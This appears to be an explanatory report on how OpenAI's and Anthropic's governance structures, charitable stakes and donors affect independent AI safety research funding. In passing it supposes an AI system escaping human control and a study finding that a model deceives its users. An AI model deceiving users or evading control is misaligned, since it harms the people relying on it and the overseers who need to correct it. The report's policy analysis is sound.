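Weiss is also skeptical of giving control to outside directors who have no financial stake. Investors, founders and cloud providers have power that doesn't appear in any charter, because a startup can't survive without money, chips and key staff. Even directors who care only about the public may give way if the company would otherwise fail. OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, but he soon returned.

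Part-time outside directors also usually understand a technology less well than founders who have worked on it for years, so a well-meaning director might approve a dangerous model or block a harmless one. Weiss concedes that outsiders may be better at judging a product's effects on society. But where the main danger is technical, as with a system that might escape human control, a profit-seeking founder could make the better decision.

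These arguments rest mostly on theory and on how startups normally work, not on data about which structures led to safer products. The point about knowledge is also a good argument for independent research, because directors who can't match the founders' expertise would benefit from safety researchers who report to the board and whose budget the founders don't control.

### What the nonprofit received in 2025

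In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and reduce the nonprofit to a minority shareholder. The nonprofit would have hired its own staff and paid for charitable work in health care, education and science. Former employees, AI researchers and legal scholars asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and on October 28 it completed a revised version of the plan.

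The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake worth about $130 billion, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest, according to *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (Route Fifty, 2025). The stake had grown during the negotiations. In January 2025 press reports put it at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain calculates was between 9 and 19 percent of the company. By September OpenAI was promising more than $100 billion, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025). Part of the increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's percentage also rose while two attorneys general were examining whether it was getting a fair deal.

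OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the old caps to show whether 26 percent was a good price for giving them up. Suppose investors and employees could have received $1 trillion in total before reaching their caps, and the nonprofit would have received 2 percent of payouts until then. If the company eventually pays its owners $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $130 billion under the new terms, compared with $10 billion under the old ones. If the company pays out $3 trillion, the nonprofit gets $780 billion plus the value of any extra shares, compared with $2 trillion under the old terms. The nonprofit would receive the same amount under either arrangement if total payouts were about $1.35 trillion.

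The public may therefore have lost a great deal in the scenario the caps were designed for, in which one company earns a large part of the world's income. But the exchange was probably an improvement for safety research, because the Foundation owns something valuable now and doesn't have to wait for extraordinary profits.

The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if the value of OpenAI's stock rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A 26 percent stake worth $130 billion implies a company worth $500 billion, so the target is about $5 trillion if the number of shares stays the same. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the nonprofit toward releasing models quickly. The pressure would be greatest near the deadline. If the shares had risen ninefold after 14 years, the Foundation could lose all the additional shares because of a year's delay to fix a dangerous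 model. In its 2025 tax filing, the Foundation valued its rights to additional shares at about $26.8 billion, on top of $140.2 billion in equity.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The two attorneys general agreed not to object to the restructuring after OpenAI accepted a set of conditions. The California Department of Justice (2025) recorded them in a signed agreement, and Delaware's attorney general announced similar ones in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). These matter most for safety:

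- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an effective right of approval over the company's actions in this area. It can stop the release of a model, even one that the company's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The chair may attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors get. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, was the first chair under the new structure.
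- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must have no seat on the company's board.
- The company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees without charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

The first two conditions address the conflict between safety and sales. If the committee blocks a model, the company's directors can't cite lost revenue as a reason to resist. But the conditions don't set a minimum budget for safety research or protect the people who do it. The committee could have the power to stop a dangerous model and still not learn of the danger, because the company had cut the team that would have found it.

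Not For Private Gain argues that it is unrealistic to expect part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees, and calls for the committee to have full-time staff and outside experts. It also notes that a September 2024 document defining the committee's powers isn't public.

The condition on access is unusually strong because it gives the Foundation a contractual right to ask for unreleased models, which it couldn't get with money alone. Any arrangement must preserve the value of the intellectual property. The agreement doesn't mention outside researchers who receive the Foundation's grants, so the board would have to decide whether they could benefit.

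All of these rights depend on a Foundation board that largely overlaps with the company's. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except Kolter also served on the company's board. If the Foundation demanded access to a model and the company refused, nearly the same people would be on both sides of the dispute. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

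Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The attempt to fire Altman is a partial counterexample, but it is weak evidence of control because it failed. Route Fifty reports that OpenAI did not respond when the news organization CalMatters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence.

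Other investors also have some power over the company's board, because shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If votes follow share ownership, the Foundation's 26 percent is not quite enough to block a removal, but the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining shares to carry one out. The Foundation would choose the replacements, so investors could remove a director for being too cautious but couldn't install one of their own.

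The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks the agreements. OpenAI must give California at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a sale of control, a change in the company's mission or the loss of its own right to appoint directors. Senior company executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. This is more supervision than most charities receive. But the California agreement applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, so an outside researcher who thought the safety committee had ignored a danger could complain but couldn't enforce the agreement.

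Elon Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026 because he sued too late, so the case didn't settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. The result is no evidence either way about whether the restructuring was proper.

### A public charity with no minimum payout

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation, and has no duty to pay out 5 percent of its assets each year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Aprill, a scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* why it still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators speculated that the restructuring had changed its status.

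The difference is worth billions of dollars a year to potential grant recipients. Five percent of $130 billion is $6.5 billion, while the Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion, or about 0.8 percent, in the year from March 2026. The limits on business holdings could also have forced a private foundation to sell part of such a large stake. As a public charity, the Foundation can spend slowly and keep nearly all its wealth in one company indefinitely.

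The Foundation has a practical reason to spend slowly at first. It began 2025 with about $14 million on hand, and most of its wealth is still stock in a company whose shares have no public market. Novo Nordisk pays its foundation large dividends, but OpenAI was expecting a loss for 2026. The Foundation therefore has to sell shares or raise cash another way before it can make large grants. A stock market listing would make that easier. In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, but it has not settled on a date, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

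### Where the grants have gone

In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI reported $7,610,333 in grants. In 2025, the year the Foundation became the country's richest charity, the total rose to about $41 million, for more than 200 organizations. Almost all of this seems to have gone through a single program for community groups, because the Foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits that December. Their work included job training for young people, veterans' mental health and teaching people about AI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). If the two totals count the same grants, the Foundation gave almost nothing for research on model safety in 2025.

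The Foundation's spending increased sharply in 2026. In March its chair promised at least $1 billion over the next year for disease research, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programs (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The table combines the Foundation's announcements, including *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026), with figures from Inside Philanthropy and *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026).

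| Announced in 2026 | Purpose | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| April | Using AI against Alzheimer's disease | 100 |
| May | Research on jobs and the economy | 250 |
| June | AI resilience, with grants still being finalized | More than 130 |
| June | Community groups, from the 2025 fund | 9.5 |
| September | Public datasets for medical research | More than 125 |
| October | Community groups, from the 2026 fund | 50 |

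These add up to about $665 million, and AI resilience accounts for roughly a fifth. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese technology site TMTPost (2026). It appears to have met its target for 2026, at least in commitments. The larger $25 billion pledge is harder to judge because OpenAI declined to tell The Chronicle of Philanthropy when it would spend the money. The company's 2023 promise of computing power for its Superalignment team had no yearly schedule either.

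Model safety shares the AI resilience money with three other areas: defenses against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, and AI's effects on young people, according to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. The June announcement named no recipients and did not divide the $130 million among the areas. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, but the actual figure could be far higher or lower. It is not established how much money reached model safety researchers, or who they were. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project, which supports outside researchers, was a separate commitment.

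Staff at the OpenAI Foundation investigate possible grants and recommend them to the board, according to the Foundation's job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*. The final decision therefore belongs to the directors, most of whom also run the company. The advertisement seeks a "founding grantmaker" for model safety, so the Foundation had not yet hired the person who would build the program when it posted the job. The role includes funding independent tests of models, industry standards and basic research, and helping grantees use AI resources.

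Wojciech Zaremba, who leads AI resilience, co-founded OpenAI. Heath reports that he worked at the company for more than a decade and left its frontier research in March 2026 to join the Foundation. His experience partly addresses Weiss's objection about outsiders' competence, since few philanthropists understand these systems as well. However, it does not make the program appear more independent, because a researcher who wants money to investigate a flaw in ChatGPT must apply to a program led by someone who helped to build OpenAI.

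Zaremba has also argued for an agenda broader than technical alignment. He writes that OpenAI's early team thought making AI benefit society mainly required solving technical alignment, but that the Foundation now regards alignment as one part of the problem. He told Heath that "there is no way to align fire" and that people need to be resilient to the outcomes. An independent funder could reasonably reach the same view, because better vaccines and stronger computer security would help regardless of which company's model caused the harm.

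But the broader agenda is also less likely to conflict with OpenAI's commercial interests. Research on protective equipment for a pandemic is unlikely to delay an OpenAI product, while a study showing that its newest model deceives users could delay one for months. Work on young people falls in between, because it might lead to limits on how teenagers use ChatGPT. How the Foundation divides its money among the four areas would be better evidence of its independence than the total amount it spends.

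### Funding research that could reduce the fund

Suppose a Foundation grantee publishes a finding that cuts OpenAI's value by 1 percent. The Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $1.3 billion, ten times the amount of its first AI resilience grants. A director who considered only the Foundation's wealth might conclude that the grant was a bad investment. Not For Private Gain describes how this conflict might lead the Foundation to avoid safety research that exposes risks in OpenAI's models and to favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT.

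However, a loss of that size wouldn't force the Foundation to cut its research budget. After a 1 percent fall it would still have $128.7 billion, enough to spend $1 billion a year for more than a century. If the shares lost half their value, it could fund the same program for 65 years, provided it could sell them. Its low payout protects the budget, as it does at the Novo Nordisk Foundation. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 5 percent of its assets each year, a 1 percent fall would cut its annual budget by $65 million, and a 50 percent fall would cut it by $3.25 billion.

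The people who decide how to use the Foundation's money are currently a greater danger to safety research than a shortage of funds. The Foundation can easily afford to pay for research with unwelcome findings, but its directors may hesitate because they are also responsible for the company those findings would hurt. They can also justify protecting the share price as a way to preserve the charity's wealth.

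OpenAI considers the connection an advantage. As Taylor argued when he announced the restructuring, the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation's stake will be worth and the more it can give away. His arithmetic is correct, and the Foundation's equity gained about $10 billion between October and the end of 2025, nearly 80 times the amount of the first AI resilience grants. The argument is strong for medical research, because a discovery about Alzheimer's disease would not threaten OpenAI's sales. It is much weaker for model safety research, which may be most valuable when it shows that the company should slow down.

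Some observers compare the OpenAI Foundation with the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which also controls a company and funds research. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, is consistently open about its work, and makes large, predictable grants. They overstate the board's independence, since the foundation and its drug company share a chair. But the Danish foundation treats that overlap as a temporary exception, while at OpenAI overlap is the normal arrangement. The Danish foundation also gave away about 1.6 percent of its assets in 2025, roughly twice the share that the OpenAI Foundation planned to give in 2026.

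One alternative is the model California used in the 1990s, when regulators made nonprofit health insurers that became for-profit companies preserve their charitable assets for the public. The deals created the California Endowment and other foundations, with boards separate from the companies that had produced the money. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that OpenAI's restructuring lacks this separation, although a foundation of that kind would also have to give up control of the company.

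The evidence on how OpenAI treats critics is mixed. During the Musk lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had questioned its restructuring, including the San Francisco Foundation, to look for links to Musk. Some saw this as intimidation. Yet PICO California, a member of the main coalition of critics, received $450,000 from the OpenAI Foundation with no unusual limits on its advocacy, and planned to keep campaigning. The OpenAI Foundation's 2026 community grants also let recipients use any company's AI tools, or none.

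The coalition wants the Foundation to diversify its assets in case AI share prices collapse. The Foundation could apparently do so without giving up control of OpenAI. Its right to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, Class N. The California agreement preserves that right for as long as the Foundation holds those shares and does not mention a minimum economic stake. After a listing, the Foundation could gradually sell its ordinary shares and keep the Class N stock. Other investors could then remove directors more easily, but the Foundation would still name their successors. It would also lose much less money if a safety finding hurt OpenAI.

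## Anthropic, its trust and its Public Benefit Fund

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint OpenAI's directors and owns a large block of its shares, so a decision to stop a dangerous model could reduce the charity's wealth. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, separates control from financial interest. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's directors, but the trust's one share carries no claim on profits. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company announced in October 2026, has shares with a claim on profits but no ordinary votes.

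Anthropic owns the Fund and pays for its own safety research from the company's budget, although having one body hold the votes and another hold the wealth looks like the arrangement that would best protect a research fund.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and seven technology companies bought another 313 million at the same price in a private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of stock.

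| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | An LLC owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
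| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

OpenAI also has a Class N, but that stock appoints its directors. Anthropic's Class N has almost no say in anything.

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors and the Trust elects the other four. The founders can win any general vote with their single share. The company's filing warned buyers of Class A stock that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

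The public's votes do count if the founders are deadlocked. If three founders favor a proposal, two oppose it and two abstain, neither side has a majority, so the votes of the founders' share divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If Class A holders split 60 to 40, the founders' share does too, and the public gets its choice. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of them remain in their LLC for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiration date, so it could long outlast the founders' share.

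These rules keep some of the investors with the most to gain from fast releases from voting. Amazon owned 14.6 percent of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4 percent, not counting some extra shares that slightly diluted both stakes, and all of their stock is Class N. But Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Its contracts with suppliers determine when it can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner points out that the existence of these rights isn't evidence that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. The contracts do mean that the directors, whoever elects them, have to keep revenue growing to pay the company's bills. Weiss made the same point about AI startups in general.

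### How trustees get their seats

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company created the Trust. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may legally balance the public interest against stockholders' returns. But that legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except stockholders or give them a personal incentive to protect the public. Anthropic wanted directors to have both that wider accountability and that incentive at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond the company.

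*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the outside lawyers who drafted the Trust, adds that the founders thought AI might soon become immensely powerful while the law still put few limits on its developers. They also believed that safety and commercial success go together, because a company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. If they are right, the Trust will rarely have to choose between safety and commercial success, but critics worry about cases where the two conflict.

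The Trust has five seats. The existing trustees fill them by majority vote, after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. The founders therefore can't use their majority of the general vote to choose trustees, but the public has no say either.

Anthropic describes the trustees as "financially disinterested". A trustee could meet that description and still accept a fee for the work, and what the trustees receive is not established. A fee would matter most if the company could raise or cut it to reward or punish them.

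Four of the five trustee seats were filled when the company went public. Neil Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them is mainly known for technical work on AI alignment. Kingston, a business ethics professor, raised this gap in mid-2026, before Stubbs joined. He thought the trustees covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but were weaker on the danger of losing control of AI systems.

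### What the trustees can do about safety research

Anthropic's filing explicitly states that the trustees have no authority to manage Anthropic or set its strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company by giving advice and choosing directors.

If Anthropic's executives cut the interpretability budget in half, the trustees could object but could not restore the money themselves. They could ask the directors they had elected to intervene, and replace them if they refused. The new directors could then order the executives to reverse the cut, or find new executives. This would take time, and the trustees would first have to learn about the cut. This power is therefore better suited to a rare and serious conflict than to a dispute over next year's budget.

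OpenAI's safety committee has more direct power because it can stop the release of a model, while Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board. The trustees' advantage is that the Trust has no money at stake. If a safety finding cut the value of each company by 10 percent, the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion stake would lose $13 billion and Anthropic's Trust would lose nothing. The body that votes Bosch's shares also has no money at stake, but the Trust differs from it in electing only part of the board.

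### The dispute over the Trust's power

The best-known criticism predates the public offering. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust. Anthropic had disclosed that a supermajority could change the Trust, but not what percentage was required. Stein-Perlman couldn't see how publishing that number would hurt the company unless it made the Trust look weak.

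He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. He reported in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that amending the Trust's provisions required a vote above a defined threshold. He wrote that finding nothing worse slightly improved his view, but his concerns remained. His argument from secrecy was only suggestive, since companies keep many harmless agreements private, but Anthropic could have answered it by disclosing one number.

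Anthropic set up the Trust as a purpose trust, not a charitable one, so an attorney general would not have the usual power to enforce its terms for the public. Under the original terms, the company could enforce the trust agreement, and so could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of the company for long enough. Investors are more likely to sue a trustee for being too cautious than for allowing the release of a dangerous model.

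The public offering moved the power to overrule the Trust toward people inside the company. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust together with the employees, whose Class E shares vote on a few protected subjects. Outside investors can't win a general vote against the founders.

That is probably an improvement for safety. Employees are more likely than distant shareholders to know whether the trustees have a good reason to object, and requiring their consent makes it harder for founders to remove an inconvenient Trust. But many employees also own stock and would lose money if a model were delayed for long, so they would be least independent in the kind of dispute the Trust exists to settle.

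Some legal scholars prefer a trust that investors can end. Fortune (2026) described a law paper that took this view of Anthropic's terms before the offering and compared AI companies with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker that had an independent board under its owner, Unilever. During boycotts that began in July 2021, Unilever's market value fell by at least $20 billion over several months, though a fall of that size may have had other causes too. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive and spun off its ice cream businesses.

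Owners who can't overrule a guardian may therefore find a way around it. An AI company's investors could, for example, move money and staff to a rival. A formal override might make them more willing to tolerate the guardian in ordinary times. But if they can use it whenever caution becomes expensive, the guardian can't be relied on to protect the public in those cases.

There is also some doubt about how many directors the Trust freely chooses. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. Kingston tried to reproduce the count and thought the company was probably including Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder. After another director left in May, by his count the Trust had chosen three of the remaining six.

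The trustees now choose four of the seven directors, but Zinner notes that one of those four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the Trust has to give that approval, the trustees can fill only three seats on their own, and those three directors would need a fourth vote to replace the chief executive.

Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but he considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees chosen for their experience of large institutions may be very good at spotting a conflict of interest or a badly run board, but they may be less able to tell whether the company has stopped funding an important line of alignment work.

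Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Other experts told the news agency that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. A board elected by the Trust could sincerely decide that a fast release benefits humanity, and a court would find nothing in the structure to show that the decision was wrong.

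### The Public Benefit Fund

On October 18, 2026, a month before the offering, Anthropic announced it would commit 5 percent of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund. Its board could add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline. Lichtenberg reports that the initial 5 percent came to 846.8 million Class N shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price, roughly two and a half times the net assets of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute.

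The Fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people. Its main example of such a group is workers who lose income because of AI. Anthropic had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that problem, and it thought bolder measures might be necessary.

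Anthropic owns the LLC, which owns Anthropic shares, so the company in effect owns part of itself. It loses control of this wealth only when the Fund gives some of it away. The OpenAI Foundation shares directors with OpenAI but is much more separate from the company in this respect, because its assets belong to a charity and two attorneys general supervise it.

The announcement made the commitment "subject to stockholder approval". Stockholders had still not approved it three days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). According to Lichtenberg's account of the filing, Anthropic had put the shares into the Fund by October 26, but he doesn't mention a vote. The Associated Press was still describing the 5 percent as a pledge in mid-November. These accounts don't establish that stockholders approved the plan. If Anthropic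 held the vote after the offering and under the ordinary rules, the founders' share alone could have been enough to approve it.

It is also unclear who directs the Fund. As of October 21, Anthropic had named no overseers, recipients or payment schedule, but had promised details of the Fund's governance in the coming months. The owner of an LLC ordinarily chooses its managers, so Anthropic's board or executives would be in charge unless the company has agreed otherwise.

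It is also unclear whether Anthropic can take the shares back. An LLC's owner can usually rewrite its operating agreement, so Anthropic could reclaim the shares or change the Fund's purpose unless it accepted a restriction in its charter or in a contract with an outsider. The only clear limit in the announcement is that none of the equity will pay for lobbying or political giving.

The Fund doesn't have to spend a minimum each year, because the payout rule for private foundations doesn't apply to it. LLCs also disclose less than charitable foundations. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to judge. If the Fund bought shares in a company that retrains workers, outsiders might struggle to tell whether this was a gift, an investment or help for one of Anthropic's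 customers.

Anthropic's argument for flexibility is a reasonable case for letting the Fund make many kinds of payment, but it doesn't justify Anthropic owning the Fund. Nobody knows yet how AI will affect employment, and a fund that can pay households directly might help people sooner than one that has to find a suitable charity. An LLC owned by an independent trust could make the same payments, and Anthropic could not cancel them in a bad year.

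The Fund will also need cash. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic does not plan to pay dividends, so the Fund will have to sell shares or give them away directly. Class N stock generally converts to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it, which should make it easy to sell now that Class A trades publicly. Until the Fund sells shares, it holds only Anthropic stock.

### What happens if the company triples in value

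Under one of two possible readings, Anthropic's formula measures every step from the original baseline. If the company's value starts at 100, the board may add 2 percent of the shares to the Fund when the value reaches 150, and again at 200, 250 and 300. If the value triples, the Fund could therefore hold 13 percent of the shares, made up of the initial 5 percent and four additions totaling 8 percent.

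Under the other reading, the steps compound, so each starts where the last ended. The first comes at 150, the second at 225 and the third at 337.5. A company that triples from 100 to 300 has passed only two of them, and the Fund could hold 9 percent.

| Company's value compared with the baseline | Fund's largest share, counting from the baseline | Fund's largest share, compounding |
|---|---|---|
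| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 9% | 7% |
| 3 times | 13% | 9% |
| 5 times | 21% | 11% |
| 10 times | 41% | 15% |

The announcement supports the first reading, because it refers to every 50 percent increase "above a set baseline" and mentions only one baseline. But under that reading, the formula would assign the Fund 101 percent of the shares if the company grew to 25 times the baseline. Anthropic may have meant the steps to compound, or it may plan a cap. It said in October that it would publish the milestones later, along with more about how the Fund works.

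If the baseline were $1 trillion and the company reached $3 trillion, a 13 percent stake would be worth $390 billion, a 9 percent stake $270 billion, and the original 5 percent, with no additions, $150 billion. Every addition is at the board's discretion, so it can make none without breaking any promise.

The formula does give the Trust some indirect influence over the money, because the Trust elects four of the seven directors who decide on the additions. It also ties the Fund to the company's success more closely than an ordinary block of shares would, because growth can increase both the value of each share and the number of shares in the Fund. Anthropic presents this as a way to devote more of its gains to the public as they get larger. That logic is sound for helping displaced workers, whose need may grow along with AI companies' profits. The design would be worse for funding research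 that might slow the company down, because the people running such a fund would know that a damaging finding could cost it the next 2 percent as well as part of what it already had.

Anthropic issued about 1.4 billion new shares in the November offering and private sale, which reduced the percentage of the company that existing shares represent. If 846.8 million shares were exactly 5 percent of the company beforehand, they were at most 4.6 percent afterward.

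### Why the Fund doesn't separate safety research

Anthropic lists AI safety and interpretability research among the public benefit work it does inside the company, along with applied biomedical research and discounts for nonprofits. It says it keeps this work in the company because the work has commercial value as well as a public benefit.

The Fund is thus for work that the company has no commercial reason to do. Safety research stays on the operating budget because it helps the business, so the Fund does not change the tie between revenue and safety research. Anthropic's stated reason here is financial, though it could also have cited the benefits of early access to its models.

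The company's reasoning is fair for some safety research. If the research makes Claude more reliable and customers pay for reliability, it would be odd to treat the cost as charity. But other safety research has little commercial value. For example, a demonstration that the next model can't be made safe in time would help the public much more than the company, at least in the short run.

Research with a large public benefit and little for-profit value would qualify for the Fund under Anthropic's own test. The "large donations to traditional nonprofits" mentioned in the announcement could include gifts to independent safety laboratories, but the announcement contains no commitment to make them. Even if the Fund made such gifts, Anthropic would probably still choose the recipients.

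### The founders' pledge and the employee match

Anthropic's founders and employees have separately promised to give away stock. Together with the Fund, these promises cover roughly 20 percent of the company's shares, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

The seven founders have each pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, according to ABC News, or 80 percent of their Anthropic equity, according to Lichtenberg. These amounts may be nearly the same, since the founders' wealth is mostly in Anthropic stock. Lichtenberg puts each founder's holding at about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. If all seven fulfilled their pledges at that price, they would donate about $112 billion, more than one and a half times the value of the Fund, and each would have about $4 billion left.

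The founders would lose very little control by giving away their shares. Their power comes from the single Class F share, which carries 50.1 percent of the general vote however few other shares they own. Founders of most companies lose votes when they donate stock, and some delay their gifts for that reason. Anthropic's founders don't have that reason to delay. But their gifts also won't reduce their control over the company that employs the safety researchers.

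The published accounts of the pledge describe nothing that would make it legally binding. They mention no recipient or deadline, and if a promise is only to give to charity in general, no particular charity can sue to enforce it. The founders' main incentive to keep the pledge is their reputation. That incentive may be strong, because the company has advertised the pledge and counts it toward the 20 percent.

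Each founder also appears free to decide where the money goes. A founder could give shares to an independent research foundation, which would sell them and choose its own projects. Another could use a donor-advised fund and keep recommending grants for decades. Both would fulfill the pledge, but only the first would give safety researchers a funder where no one from Anthropic chooses who gets the grants.

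In the employee program, staff pledge some of their equity to charity and Anthropic contributes matching shares. About half take part. The Fund's 5 percent and the founders' roughly 8 percent leave about 7 percent of the company for employees' pledges and the match, though this is a rough estimate from rounded figures. At the offering price, that stake would be worth close to $100 billion.

An employee's pledge becomes irreversible once the shares belong to a charity or sit in a donor-advised fund, but public descriptions of the program don't specify when that happens or how many shares Anthropic adds for each one an employee gives. If the employee chooses where the matching shares go, as in most corporate matching programs, the program moves funding decisions out of the company more effectively than the Fund does. For example, if an employee gave 1,000 shares to a laboratory that tests AI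 models and Anthropic matched them one for one, the laboratory would receive 2,000 shares without any executive having chosen it.

A large group of employees would also spread the decisions among people with different opinions about what safety research needs. Many of them know the technical problems well, and some may want to fund work that their employer has declined to do. But while they work at Anthropic, they depend on it for their salaries, and the value of any stock they haven't yet given away depends on how investors judge its next model.

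## Safety donors whose wealth is AI company stock

Some of the main funders of safety research are legally independent of every AI company, but their donors own stock in one. AI executives cannot cut these grants to save money, though a finding that damages the company could make the donor poorer. Funders and company leaders also often know each other well. These ties have mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, because many of its employees plan to give away part of their stock.

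### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, finds and recommends grants for wealthy donors. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, so it works closely with Coefficient's, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Coefficient had given away about $7 billion by September 2026, much of it for global health, and expected to give $2 billion that year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Since 2017 it has directed about $336 million to AI safety research, which is 30 to 40 percent of the funding traced in *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box.

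Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in the company into a nonprofit that would reinvest the returns (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). A spokesperson said they did so to avoid profiting personally, but the couple has not disclosed which nonprofit received the shares (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). A rise in Anthropic's share price now enriches the nonprofit instead of the couple, but they presumably share its purposes, so they still have a reason to want the company to do well.

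The stake was small compared with the $10 billion that, according to Coacci, the couple had put into Good Ventures. The stake may be worth several times more now, because Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to about $1.5 trillion at its listing. Moskovitz's original fortune also ties him to the industry, because it came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, builds AI models.

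The personal links are closer than the financial ones. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient (then called Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants. Coefficient has had ties to OpenAI too. It gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021 (Fortune, 2025). More recently, the OpenAI Foundation hired Jacob Trefethen, a senior Coefficient staff member, to lead its medical grants.

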